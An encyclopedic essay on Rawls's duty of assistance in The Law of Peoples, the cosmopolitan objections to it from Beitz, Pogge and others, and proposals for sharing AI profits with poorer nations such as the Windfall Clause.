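# Rawls's duty of assistance and sharing AI's benefits with poorer nations

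## What Rawls's duty of assistance requires and where it stops (1971 to 1999)

The duty of assistance is a principle of international justice that the American philosopher John Rawls proposed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). It requires societies with just or at least decent institutions to help societies that cannot yet build such institutions for themselves. The duty ends once the society receiving help can sustain decent government, even if it remains far poorer than the societies that helped it. Cosmopolitans, who hold that principles of distributive justice apply to all individuals regardless of country, think the duty ends too early. This disagreement bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because several writers have proposed that the countries and firms that gain most from AI should share the proceeds with poorer nations. How much sharing justice requires depends partly on whether the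 obligation ever ends.

### Justice within one society

The duty is easiest to understand in light of Rawls's earlier domestic theory. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asked which principles should govern a single society, which he treated as a closed system with no dealings abroad. He focused on that society's basic structure, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions, because their effects are profound and begin at birth. A labourer's child and a factory owner's child, for example, start life with different prospects that neither has done anything to deserve.

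Rawls used a thought experiment, the original position, to find fair principles for the basic structure. In it, people must agree once and for all on the ground rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which keeps them from knowing their class, their talents, or even what they will value in life. A man who knew he was rich might argue that welfare taxes are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably argue the opposite. People behind the veil can't favor their own position because they don't know what it is.

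Rawls argued that people in that position would choose two principles. The first secures equal basic liberties for everyone. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if desirable positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off, a requirement Rawls called the difference principle.

Suppose a society has two equally large groups and can choose among three economic systems. The first gives each group an income of 10. The second gives them 30 and 15, because higher rewards at the top encourage investment that also raises wages at the bottom. The third gives them 60 and 12. The difference principle selects the second system because the poorer group does best under it, even though the third produces the largest total. The principle also has no cutoff, so it still applies to new tax laws and inventions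 however comfortable the worst-off become.

None of this applied between nations. In 1971 Rawls gave the principles of international justice only a few pages (377 to 379), where he imagined a further agreement between representatives of nations who do not know how powerful their own nations are. He expected "no surprises" and thought they would accept the equality of nations, self-determination, self-defence, the keeping of treaties and limits on the conduct of war. He offered this as only an indication of the principles, but it does not mention poverty or include a duty to assist anyone.

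### The second original position

*The Law of Peoples* develops that sketch into a theory whose units are peoples. Rawls defines a people as a politically organised society that has a moral character and is willing to offer other peoples fair terms and keep to them. He avoided the word "state" because he associated it with the traditional powers to wage war for reasons of policy and to treat a population however its rulers please, both of which he wanted to deny.

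Rawls sorted societies into five kinds: liberal peoples, "decent" peoples, outlaw states, burdened societies and benevolent absolutisms. The first two are well-ordered. A decent people need not be democratic, but it is peaceful, respects human rights and consults the groups that make it up, and its officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common good. Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Outlaw states refuse to follow a reasonable law of peoples. The duty of assistance applies to burdened societies. Benevolent absolutisms honour human rights but are not well-ordered, because they give their members no meaningful part in political decisions.

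In the second original position the parties speak for whole peoples. They do not know the size of their territory or population, their relative strength, their natural resources or their level of economic development. They do know that conditions at home are good enough to make constitutional democracy possible. Rawls ran the procedure for liberal peoples and then again for decent ones, and argued that both would accept the same eight principles, which in shortened form are these:

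1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may defend themselves, but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They assist peoples whose unfavourable conditions prevent a just or decent political and social order.

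Nothing on the list resembles the difference principle, partly because of how Rawls set up the choice. In the domestic case, the parties compare rival theories, including utilitarianism. In the international case, they start with familiar principles from the history of international law, see no reason to depart from them, and debate only how to interpret them. The representatives never consider a global difference principle, so its absence from the list is weak evidence that they would have rejected it.

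The representatives' aims matter more. Individuals in the first original position try to secure a good share of what Rawls calls primary goods, such as income, liberties and opportunities, because they will need these whatever they turn out to value. A people's interests are instead its independence and security, its free institutions, the well-being of its citizens, and the respect of other peoples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), the representatives therefore know that their peoples have enough to be well-ordered and need no more. If these are a people's interests, it has no grounds for complaint just because another people is richer.

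Rawls also argued that no people will accept, as a first principle, that benefits to another people can outweigh hardships to itself. This argument works well against utilitarianism, his target. It is less clear that it would defeat a rule favouring the poorest peoples, since no representative behind the veil of ignorance knows whether their own people is among the poorest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two further themes in the book. One is respect for peoples' decisions about saving, education and population, which largely determine how rich they become. The other is that the world has no basic structure like a country's, only the principles by which peoples govern their dealings with one another. The second reading needs some care, because Rawls imagines an organisation for fair trade, a cooperative bank and a Confederation of Peoples, and refers several times to the basic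 structure of the "Society of Peoples", his name for the peoples that follow these principles.

### Who is burdened, and who must help

Rawls called the eighth principle "especially controversial" in a footnote and left its defence to a later part of the book. Oddly, all the parties who adopt it represent well-ordered peoples, so the societies that would receive assistance have no representative when the parties settle its terms.

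Rawls defines burdened societies on page 106. They are not aggressive, but their political and cultural traditions cannot support a well-ordered regime, and they are short of skills and expertise. Often they also lack the "material and technological resources" they would need. A lack of technology can therefore be part of a society's burden, but a society with enough machines and money may still be burdened if its institutions and traditions cannot support decent government. Rawls states that not all burdened societies are poor, and that not all well-ordered ones are rich.

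The reference entry *Burdened societies* (2015) defines burdened societies slightly differently, as those that lack the means to fulfil their citizens' human rights. The two definitions often cover the same societies, but Rawls's standard is higher because he treats respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for decent institutions. For him, a society that feeds and protects its members but never consults them is not yet well-ordered.

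The duty falls on well-ordered peoples, both liberal and decent, who act through their governments and any common organisations they set up. Rawls assigned no share of it to companies. He also foresaw that motivating citizens would be difficult, because they make sacrifices much more readily for people with whom they share institutions, a language and a history than for strangers. He hoped that this sense of affinity would grow as peoples worked together, and he gave statesmen the task of encouraging it.

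### The three guidelines

Rawls gave three guidelines for carrying out the duty. The first is that a well-ordered society need not be wealthy. He drew this from his account of saving between generations in *A Theory of Justice*, where the parties must decide how much each generation should save for the next without knowing which generation they belong to. Rawls thought they would ask little of poor generations and more of richer ones. Savings in his sense include knowledge, skills and culture as well as factories. Once just institutions are firmly in place, the required rate of net saving falls to zero. People may keep saving for grand projects, but justice no longer requires it, and he suspected that beyond some point great wealth is more of a hindrance than a help.

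In 1999 Rawls wrote that assistance to burdened societies and saving for later generations "express the same underlying idea." Both are meant to bring about and preserve just institutions, not to raise wealth for its own sake. The parallel explains the form of the duty better than it justifies it. Rawls set the difference principle aside between generations because later generations can do nothing for the first and poorest one, but rich peoples can do a great deal for poor peoples who are alive at the same time. He also kept the difference principle within each generation, alongside the savings principle, but added no similar principle to the duty of assistance between peoples.

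The second guideline concerns political culture, which Rawls considered "all-important". He believed that a people's wealth comes from its political culture, the traditions behind its institutions, and its members' industriousness and cooperative talents. He conjectured that, except in marginal cases, no society has so few resources that it could not become well-ordered if it were sensibly organised and governed. His examples were Japan, which had done very well with few resources, and Argentina, which had run into serious difficulties despite having many.

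Rawls's best evidence came from *Poverty and Famines* (1981), by the economist Amartya Sen. The book examined four famines: Bengal in 1943, the Sahel in 1972 and 1973, Ethiopia from 1972 to 1974, and Bangladesh in 1974. Sen found that a fall in food production need not be the main cause of a famine, or even a minor one. In these cases the fall was too small to have caused mass starvation under a government that cared for all its people and had a reasonable system of public support. The governments had failed to distribute and supplement the food there was. Rawls quotes Sen's conclusion that "famines are economic disasters, not just food crises."

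Rawls's second example, also taken from Sen, is the Indian state of Kerala, which expanded women's education, property rights and role in politics in the late 1970s. Its birth rate fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991. Over the same period, China used coercion and its birth rate fell from 2.8 to 2.0.

These cases support the fairly modest claim that institutions can matter more than resources in preventing starvation and relieving population pressure, but they do not establish that political culture explains why some nations are rich and others poor. Sen's four famines show how food moved, or failed to move, inside a country. They provide little evidence about whether trade rules, debts or colonial history had helped to make that country poor. Rawls worded the larger claim about political culture as a belief and a conjecture, but it is important to his argument because, if a people's wealth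 depends mainly on its own political culture, large transfers are not obviously the remedy for poverty or obviously owed.

The second guideline changes the kind of help that is owed, but Rawls says that the duty itself is "in no way diminished" by the importance of culture. Money is often essential, but handing it out will not correct political injustice, and he thought that "throwing funds" at a burdened society was usually a mistake. He also ruled out force, which leaves advice, pressure on governments to honour human rights, and attention to the interests of women. Donors may attach conditions to aid, for instance that a society stop violating women's human rights, and he denied that such conditions improperly undermine its religion or culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that peoples could fulfil the duty as much through technical know-how, information and help with institutions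 as through money.

The third guideline is that assistance should aim to enable a burdened society to manage its own affairs reasonably and rationally and to join the other well-ordered peoples as an equal. Donors must therefore not act paternalistically. They also may not insist on liberal democracy, because a decent society that is not liberal meets the aim. Rawls thought it unreasonable for a liberal people's foreign policy to include subsidies meant to make other peoples more liberal. These limits rest on his view that it is good for people to belong to a political society of their own and to feel at home in its public life. A people loses some of that good if donors keep directing its affairs after it can manage them itself.

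### The cut-off point

Because its aim is fixed, the duty has a cut-off point, after which it requires nothing more. For example, a country might come out of a civil war with an average income of $1,500 a year, no working courts, few trained officials and no way to feed its population through a drought. Well-ordered peoples send money, train judges and civil servants, and help set up a food relief system. Twenty years later, the country has a government that its members accept as just, it respects human rights, and it survives a bad harvest without a famine. Average income is $3,000, compared with $60,000 in the countries that helped.

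This country is poor but well-ordered, so the duty of assistance towards it has ended. Rawls writes on page 111 that further assistance is not required even though the society "may still be relatively poor." Suppose a new technology doubles incomes in the richer countries and leaves incomes in this one unchanged. The gap grows from $57,000 to $117,000, and the duty still requires nothing. If the same gap had opened between two groups of citizens in one country, the difference principle would apply, and the richer group's gains would have to be justified by what they did for the poorer group.

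Rawls described the duty as "a principle of transition". It requires helping a society until it can determine its own future. After that, the society is responsible for its own wealth, and if its members want more, they can save more or borrow from other peoples. Rawls's main objection to a global difference principle of the kind that the philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge had discussed was that it has no such stopping point. He illustrated this with an example of two societies that save at different rates.

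Rawls gave no income figure for the cut-off point, and he accepted that people may disagree about when a society has reached it. How much wealth a society needs depends on its history and its conception of justice. Its people's basic needs must be met, and Rawls defined these as what citizens require to take advantage of their society's rights, liberties and opportunities. These needs include economic means. The threshold can probably move under this definition, because a society needs more resources if taking part in public life comes to require new schooling or equipment.

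The book also does not specify whether the duty resumes if a society's just institutions begin to fail. The stated aim to "realize and preserve" such institutions suggests that it would, though because of that failure and not because other countries had become richer.

### Limits on poverty and inequality beyond the duty

Assistance may stop once a society is well-ordered, but a well-ordered society must still protect its members from starvation. It must honour human rights, including the right to life, which Rawls says includes "the means of subsistence and security" (page 65). He agrees with the philosopher Henry Shue that subsistence covers a minimum of economic security, since nobody can make sensible use of a liberty without some economic means. A government that allows preventable starvation shows a lack of concern for human rights, and its society is not well-ordered, whatever its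 constitution promises. This requirement guarantees every individual a minimum but does not limit inequality above it.

Earlier, on page 38, Rawls also provides for mutual assistance in times of famine and drought, and for meeting basic needs in all reasonable liberal and decent societies as far as possible. This is a little awkward, because a footnote five pages later limits the duty of assistance to burdened societies. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read him as saying that well-ordered peoples owe one another help in emergencies, which differs from the long work of building institutions.

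Rawls held that inequality between peoples is unjust when it has unjust effects on the basic structure of the Society of Peoples, or on relations among peoples and their members. To see when this happens, he took three reasons for reducing inequality within a country and asked whether each applies between peoples.

The most obvious reason to reduce inequality is to relieve the hardship of the poor, and Rawls thought the duty of assistance does all that is needed for this. Another is that large gaps in wealth can lead to stigma, so that some people are treated as inferiors. Rawls argued that feelings of inferiority between peoples are unjustified once each has its own liberal or decent government, because each can then decide for itself how much wealth matters. This argument is hasty, because it shows at most that citizens of a poorer country have no good reason to feel inferior, and richer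 countries may still treat them as inferiors.

The remaining reason, fairness in political processes, still applies once every society is well-ordered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gap so deep that poorer peoples can no longer negotiate treaties as equals, which would be a reason, in Rawls's own terms, to eliminate the gap. The encyclopedia adds that Rawls would have thought such a gap unlikely among well-ordered peoples, who are satisfied with their position and have fairly strong institutions even when poor.

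Rawls was stricter about trade. He supposed that peoples behind the veil of ignorance would agree to free and competitive markets, but only within a fair framework, and on the assumption that the larger and wealthier nations do not monopolise the market, form a cartel or act as an oligopoly. He expected unjustified inequalities among peoples to develop gradually unless fair background conditions were maintained from one generation to the next.

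Rawls was not consistent about how to remedy the unjustified distributive effects of cooperative organisations. On page 43 he writes that these effects would have to be corrected and "taken into account by the duty of assistance". On page 115 he places the correction in the basic structure of the Society of Peoples and does not mention the duty. A remedy that works only through the duty of assistance would end at the cut-off point, while a correction to the rules of trade would still be required as long as those rules produced unfair results, however well the poorer peoples governed themselves.

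## The dispute between Rawls and the cosmopolitans (1979 to 2026)

Rawls wrote *The Law of Peoples* partly in answer to cosmopolitan philosophers who had used his own theory to argue against him. Both sides object to the world as it is and think rich countries owe poor ones a good deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their real dispute is about a world in which every society is already well-ordered and protects its members from starvation. The cosmopolitans think it could still be unjust for some peoples to be much richer than others, and Rawls does not.

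### The case for a global difference principle

Charles Beitz in 1979 and Thomas Pogge in 1989 gave two reasons for applying the difference principle to the whole world. One was that birthplace is morally arbitrary. Rawls had argued that nobody deserves the class they are born into. Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency" of the same kind, so a child born in Malawi no more deserves its prospects than a labourer's child does.

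Arbitrariness alone could not justify applying Rawls's principles globally, because he applied them only to a basic structure. Beitz and Pogge therefore argued that the world has one. The rules of international trade distribute the gains from trade and set the terms on which countries and firms deal with one another, much as a country's own institutions do for its citizens. Beitz concluded that the veil of ignorance must hide people's citizenship too. People who did not know whether they were Norwegian or Malawian would then choose rules that make the world's worst-off as well off as possible.

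Brian Barry objected in 1982 that trade does not create this kind of relationship. People have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times, and nobody thinks the spice trade united East and West in one cooperative enterprise. He was right that exchange alone is not enough, but his examples apply less well to modern trade, which depends on shared rules about tariffs, patents and debts.

Simon Caney avoids the problem by dropping the premise about trade. He imagines a rich society and a poor one that know of each other but have never had contact. He sees no fair reason why a person in one should have more than an equally able and needy person in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Atlantis, which rises from the sea into a fully just world. Every Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is richer than the average person. On Caney's view, the Atlanteans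 would have to share, and a just world would become unjust merely because its members had discovered some richer people. Most philosophers in this dispute find that hard to accept, so they have mostly argued about institutions.

### Pogge's global resources tax

Pogge (1994) proposed a global resources tax in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*. He used it to defend a weaker claim than the global difference principle, that a just world order must take some account of inequality between nations.

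Under Pogge's scheme, each people keeps full control of the resources in its territory but pays a tax on whatever it extracts. Saudi Arabia could leave its oil in the ground and pay nothing. If it pumped the oil, it would pay the tax and pass some of the cost on to buyers, so Japan, which has no oil, would bear part of it. The tax could also cover pollution and some uses of land. Pogge justified the tax by saying that humanity keeps a minority stake in the planet's resources, like a shareholder who has no vote but receives a dividend.

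He suggested raising up to 1 percent of world product, then about $270 billion a year. A tax of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about a sixth of that and added about 5 cents to the price of a gallon. In a world of just societies, the money would go to the governments of the poorest countries, according to income per head and population. In the actual world, the organisation running the scheme could cut off a corrupt government and spend the money through United Nations agencies or charities, or in another country where it would do more good. If a country refused to pay, the others would recover the money through duties on its exports, so the scheme would not need a world government.

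Pogge then argued that Rawls's own representatives of peoples would choose the tax. If each believes that its people has even a slight interest in a higher standard of living, each has reason to accept the tax, because none knows whether its people is rich or poor, and extra income matters more to a poor people than to a rich one. To avoid this result, Rawls has to assume that peoples have no interest in wealth beyond what just institutions need. That is a strange assumption about liberal peoples, many of which are committed to economic growth.

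Pogge also questioned the idea that the tax would take from rich countries something already theirs. Rawls denied that a society has a natural distribution that the difference principle disturbs. He held that there are only different sets of economic rules, each of which burdens the people who would do better under another. Pogge said the same of the world economy, where full national ownership of resources is one possible rule among several.

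### Rawls's two examples

Rawls replied in 1999 with two examples. In each, two liberal or decent countries start out equally rich. In the first, one country industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers what Rawls calls "a more pastoral and leisurely society." Some decades later the industrial country is twice as wealthy. In the second, both countries protect women's rights adequately but choose different policies on population growth, and again one ends up richer. Rawls thought it unacceptable in either case to tax the richer country to benefit the poorer one.

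A numerical example illustrates what troubled Rawls. Suppose the industrial and pastoral countries have equal populations and begin with an average income of $20,000. Income grows by 2 percent a year in the industrial country and not at all in the pastoral one, so after 35 years the averages are $40,000 and $20,000. A global tax then begins to take a tenth of the gap each year. The industrial country at first pays $2,000 per person to the pastoral one, which spends the money rather than investing it. After another 35 years, the industrial country produces $80,000 per person, the gap is $60,000, and the annual payment has risen to $6,000. The pastoral country's people have never wanted to live differently, and because their country has been well-ordered throughout, the duty of assistance would have required no payments.

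A true difference principle would set the rate that left the poorer country best off in the long run, rather than take a fixed share of the gap, and so would stop short of discouraging the industrial country from growing. But the payments would not end merely because the pastoral country had enough.

The example is a much weaker objection to Pogge's tax. After the first 35 years, two people, one from each country, would together produce $60,000, so a tax capped at 1 percent would raise at most $600 from them. The pastoral country might owe some of that, since Pogge suggested taxing land used for cattle.

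*Rawls' Duty of Assistance* (Maffettone 2017) reports that Rawls conceded that Pogge's tax would differ only marginally from the duty of assistance if it had a target, such as meeting basic needs and securing human rights. Rawls and Pogge might still disagree about where to set the target. Pogge's aims only partly fit a tax with a target. He wanted the money to help poor people meet their own basic needs, which can be achieved, but he also wanted the tax to keep offsetting the tendency of markets to widen inequality, and that task has no end point.

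### Whether people choose their country's wealth

Rawls's examples are persuasive because each country seems to get what it chose. But the gap in wealth takes decades to appear, and many of the people living with it by then had no part in the choice. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, makes this objection on behalf of later generations and of people at the bottom of decent but undemocratic societies, whose governments consult them but give them much less say than a vote would.

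Rawls did not treat children this way within a country. Under his domestic theory, children are guaranteed equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, however irresponsible their parents are. Beyond that, Pogge explains, their parents' failure to save may disadvantage them only to the extent that the incentive this gives parents to save improves the position of the worst-off. Many countries also soften losses that people bring on themselves, for instance through bankruptcy law.

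The libertarian Mises Review noticed the same mismatch and drew the opposite conclusion. It asked why, if an industrious country need not share with a leisurely one, the same should not be true of people within a society. Both criticisms assume that Rawls should have treated citizens and nations similarly. In *Why Rawls' Theory of Justice did not become global*, Nili argues against Pogge that Rawls's domestic and international theories are coherent if one reads the domestic theory in the spirit of Rousseau.

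Rawls's best answer is that self-government means little if other countries always offset the consequences of a people's decisions. Pogge partly agrees. He thinks a self-governing people should bear more of those consequences than outsiders do, but not necessarily all of them. This seems right. Rawls's examples count heavily against a rule that ignores national choices, but they do not show that a people should bear all the consequences of its choices.

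International rules also affect how much harm a bad decision does. Pogge compares a society that enforces debt bondage, where a father's bad loan can make his children virtual slaves, with one that guarantees every child schooling and health care. The father is responsible for the loan in both societies, but how it affects his children depends on the law. In the same way, a country that saves too little will suffer more under trade rules that favour rich countries.

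Maffettone defends Rawls by pointing out that Rawls was describing an ideal world, in which all peoples are well-ordered and follow fair principles, so evidence about today's trade rules cannot refute him. But Pogge had already based his objection on an imagined world where all societies are liberal or decent and the rich ones honour the duty of assistance. In it, 15 percent of people live in countries with an average income of $30,000 and the other 85 percent in countries with an average of $1,200. The rich countries control 82 percent of world output, so they can shape treaties on trade, loans and patents to their advantage, grow faster as a result, and bargain from a stronger position next time.

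Rawls wanted "unjustified distributive effects" corrected, but Pogge objects that Rawls gave no standard for identifying them, having rejected the kind of principle that would supply one. This is probably the most serious gap in Rawls's position, because it remains even if one accepts all his assumptions about well-ordered peoples.

### The causes of national wealth

Pogge calls Rawls's belief that wealth comes from political culture the "purely domestic poverty thesis". Some poor countries have grown quickly and others have not under the same global rules, which suggests that something inside each country made the difference. Pogge thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that the global rules have no effect. He points out that his students also perform very differently from one another, and this does not show that the quality of his teaching has no effect.

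Pogge adds that global rules help to create the bad government that Rawls blamed for poverty. International practice allows whoever controls a country to sell its natural resources and to borrow in its name, however they came to power. He calls these the resource privilege and the borrowing privilege. Suppose a general seizes power, borrows $5 billion and spends it on his army. Lenders can demand repayment from the elected government that replaces him, and the next ambitious officer knows that he too could borrow if he took over. Multinational companies could also deduct the bribes they paid to foreign officials from their taxes.

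The mechanism is plausible, but how much poverty it explains is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alan Patten and Mathias Risse challenged Pogge on this point. Whether global institutions cause poverty depends on what would have happened without them, and nobody has an uncontroversial answer to that.

Economists also disagree about how far domestic institutions explain a country's wealth. *Duties to Burdened Societies* (Pedersen 2016), a doctoral thesis at Durham University, reviews their work. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson hold that geography mattered mostly at certain moments in history, when it shaped institutions that lasted. In their account, sparsely populated North America attracted settlers who built inclusive institutions, while colonisers in more densely populated South America built institutions for extracting labour. Jeffrey Sachs thinks this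 leaves out natural resources, geopolitics and technology, and points to China as an authoritarian country whose economy grew.

Pedersen then tested what he calls the institutional thesis, that the quality of a country's institutions is the main cause of its development. He scored 102 countries in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas on income per head, quality of government, freedom from malaria, schooling, life expectancy and ethnic homogeneity, each from 0 to 1, using data mostly from 2010. He used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. If good government is necessary for high income, a country's income score should rarely exceed its government score.

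To measure this, Pedersen took the lower of each country's two scores, added these up and divided the sum by the total of the income scores. A result of 1 would mean no exceptions, and he counted anything above 0.80 as significant.

| Condition | Result as a necessary condition for high income |
|---|---|
| Schooling | 0.90 |
| Life expectancy | 0.89 |
| Freedom from malaria | 0.89 |
| Quality of government | 0.88 |
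| Ethnic homogeneity | 0.62 |

Good government passed, but so did schooling, life expectancy and freedom from malaria, with almost identical results. None was sufficient alone. Benin, Burkina Faso, Malawi, Mali, Mozambique, Senegal and Tanzania scored just above the midpoint for government, low on everything else, and the lowest possible score for income. Ghana scored 0.8 for government and 0 for both income and freedom from malaria. Even high scores on all five conditions did not guarantee wealth. Of the eight countries that had them, five were rich, including South Korea, and three were not, including Costa Rica.

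These results count against the view that institutions alone explain wealth, but they are weaker evidence that the other conditions cause it. Pedersen accepts that his study cannot show the direction of causation, and rich countries can afford better schools and clinics. The necessity test was also fairly easy to pass in this sample, because at least half the countries scored 0.2 or less for income. Malaria and schooling are not among the global rules that Pogge blames for poverty, so the study undermines Rawls's explanation more than it supports Pogge's.

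It also measures income, while Rawls's duty aims at decent institutions. Maffettone argues that Rawls needs only the modest claim that a society's initial resources matter little to whether it can become well-ordered, and Pedersen's results don't refute that claim. The results are more relevant to what kind of help is owed. If disease is holding back a reasonably well-governed country, donors cannot refuse to help on the grounds that institutions have to develop from within.

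### Coercion and the World Trade Organization

Other philosophers have defended Rawls's conclusion without relying on his view of what makes nations rich. They argue that demanding principles of equality apply only among people who live under one coercive legal system. Michael Blake's version starts from autonomy. A state defines property, enforces contracts and collects taxes by force, and it must be able to justify this to everyone it coerces, including the poorest. Principles of equality provide that justification. A Canadian may trade with Americans every day, but Canadian law governs her economic life and she has no vote in American elections.

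Samuel Freeman takes the basic structure to include nearly all of a country's law, from property to commercial contracts, and the political system that makes and revises that law. He finds nothing comparable in the world as a whole. Thomas Nagel goes further than both Freeman and Rawls. He thinks a state owes its citizens equality because it coerces them in their own name, and that outside the state there are no duties of justice, only humanitarian duties such as preventing starvation.

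Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied in 2006 with the example of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes and enforces trade rules. A country can in theory leave, but it would lose access to the markets it depends on, and members must accept the rules as a package. Cohen and Sabel conclude that the WTO has a direct rule-making relationship with the citizens of its member states. Arash Abizadeh adds that states also coerce foreigners whenever they stop them at a border.

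These replies show that coercion extends beyond state borders, but not that the difference principle applies there, and Cohen and Sabel do not claim that it does. They argue for a weaker duty of "inclusion" at the global level and keep full egalitarianism for the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in June 2026, adds that if the WTO forces harmful policies on weak countries, the obvious remedy is to make it stop, which does not require a principle of global equality. Even so, a duty of this kind would apply for as long as the institutions exist, whether or not the countries subject to them had become well-ordered. Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh later made a similar appeal to the global economy in arguing for sharing the benefits of technology.

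More recently, neo-republican philosophers have shifted the argument from coercion to domination, which they define as being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power goes unused. Most of them take a position close to Rawls's, in which the state is the main site of distributive justice and international institutions exist to keep states from dominating one another. A minority wants protection against domination built directly into global institutions.

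### Whether the duty asks too much or lacks a foundation

Maffettone thinks Rawls asks too much of rich countries, though critics usually complain that he asks too little. If a society's fortunes depend on its institutions, and well-ordered peoples must help every burdened society become well-ordered, then they must help reshape the political and social institutions of all those countries. Few cosmopolitan proposals are so ambitious, and Pogge's tax would require only money from those who pay it. The duty would also affect many people because, as Navin observes in *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?*, most of the world's poor live in societies without the institutional means to meet their basic needs.

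This point has some merit. Risse, who shares Rawls's view of institutions, doubts that outsiders can build them at all, and warns that institutions that depend on foreign help may collapse when it ends. Maffettone would keep the duty but focus it on human rights and on incentives for societies to reform themselves. Pedersen replies that some kinds of aid work in some conditions, so donors have a duty to find out where they can help.

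Kamminga (2018), in *The Internal-Rawlsian Unsustainability of Rawls's Duty of Assistance*, makes the more basic objection that nothing in Rawls's theory supports the duty. In 1993 Rawls listed only seven principles for peoples and mentioned assistance separately. He made assistance the eighth principle in 1999, and Kamminga suspects that he did so hastily, to pacify his cosmopolitan critics. The representatives of well-ordered peoples would understandably agree to help one another, but it is much harder to see why they would bind themselves to help societies that have no part in the agreement.

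David Reidy and Huw Williams have tried to justify the duty of assistance as a form of insurance. They argue that any people might become burdened through disaster, so all would want a promise of help. Kamminga answers that a people is extremely unlikely to become burdened in Rawls's ideal world, and that insurance among members of the Society of Peoples does not explain a duty to societies that were burdened from the start. Reidy also suggests that the duty could compensate for colonialism and other past wrongs. But compensation depends on the harm done. A former colonial power could pay what it owed and leave the society still burdened, while a burdened society that nobody had wronged would have no claim. Kamminga concludes that Rawls's theory permits peoples to assist burdened societies but obliges them only to repair particular wrongs.

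One possible answer draws on *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls gave individuals a natural duty to support just institutions and to help create them where none exist. *A Rawlsian Dual Duty Of Assistance* treats the duty of assistance as a specific form of this natural duty. This approach looks more promising than insurance, because natural duties hold between people whether or not they share institutions, so it matters less that burdened societies had no representative. It also yields a duty to help maintain well-ordered institutions abroad, which would cover a society that begins to fail after assistance has ended. Rawls required people to help create just institutions only when they can do so without sacrificing too much, and the same limit would answer part of Maffettone's complaint.

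## Proposals to share AI's profits and access between nations (2020 to 2026)

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI start from what AI firms and leading governments might agree to give, rather than from what justice requires of rich countries, which Rawls and his critics debated. The usual term is "AI benefit-sharing", which covers deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits beyond what markets provide.

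### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms make a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extremely large. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. They thought such profits unlikely but not implausible, since a few firms might supply AI that can do most human work.

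Firms would sign before any of them knew whether it would earn a windfall, so the expected cost of signing would be low. For a firm with a one in a thousand chance of eventually owing $500 billion, the expected cost is $500 million, and less after discounting for payments decades away. In return, the firm may gain goodwill, recruits and some protection from hostile governments.

The timing also helps with a legal problem. American company directors must act in the company's interest, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars might look like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

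An advance commitment to share profits is a little like Rawls's veil of ignorance, because firms accept the terms without knowing which of them will succeed. But a leading AI firm knows a good deal about its own chances, and the people who would receive the money have no part in the agreement.

What a firm owes each year depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold would become too low if AI made the whole economy much larger. The rates rise in brackets, like those of an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they take GWP to be $268 trillion:

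| Part of the firm's annual profit | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent of GWP | 0 percent | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent of GWP | 1 percent | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent of GWP | 20 percent | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10 percent of GWP | 50 percent | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

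The firm would give away a little under 10 percent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. They included the 1 percent bracket so that firms would get used to paying while the sums were small. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product, so Apple would have owed nothing.

A firm can also grow very large without owing anything, because the clause is based on profit, not revenue. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

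O'Keefe and colleagues think a global scheme is a sensible default, but they leave open whether to divide the money equally among states or by population, and whether poorer states should get more. One standard they suggest is to do the most good per dollar, which differs from both Rawls's standard and the global difference principle. If buying malaria nets for a poor but well-ordered country were the cheapest way to save lives, the whole payment could go there, and a burdened society might get nothing.

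### Acting before wealth concentrates

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. By then the firm might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. Or governments might break up or nationalise the firm long before it owed much. The United States broke up the Bell System, a telephone monopoly whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4 percent of world output.

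This is a good reason to doubt that the clause would pay out on the scale of the 2060 example. But breaking up or nationalising a firm does little for people abroad. If the United States nationalised an AI company, the profits would go to the American treasury. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that a promise to share profits globally would give other countries a reason to oppose nationalisation, though this seems unlikely to stop a determined government.

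Huang and Manning also understate how much the clause would require a firm to give away. They write that a firm with profits equal to 10 percent of GWP would give away about 1.81 percent of those profits. But 1.81 percent is the payment as a share of GWP, so the firm would give away about 18 percent of its profits. This error does not affect their objection about timing.

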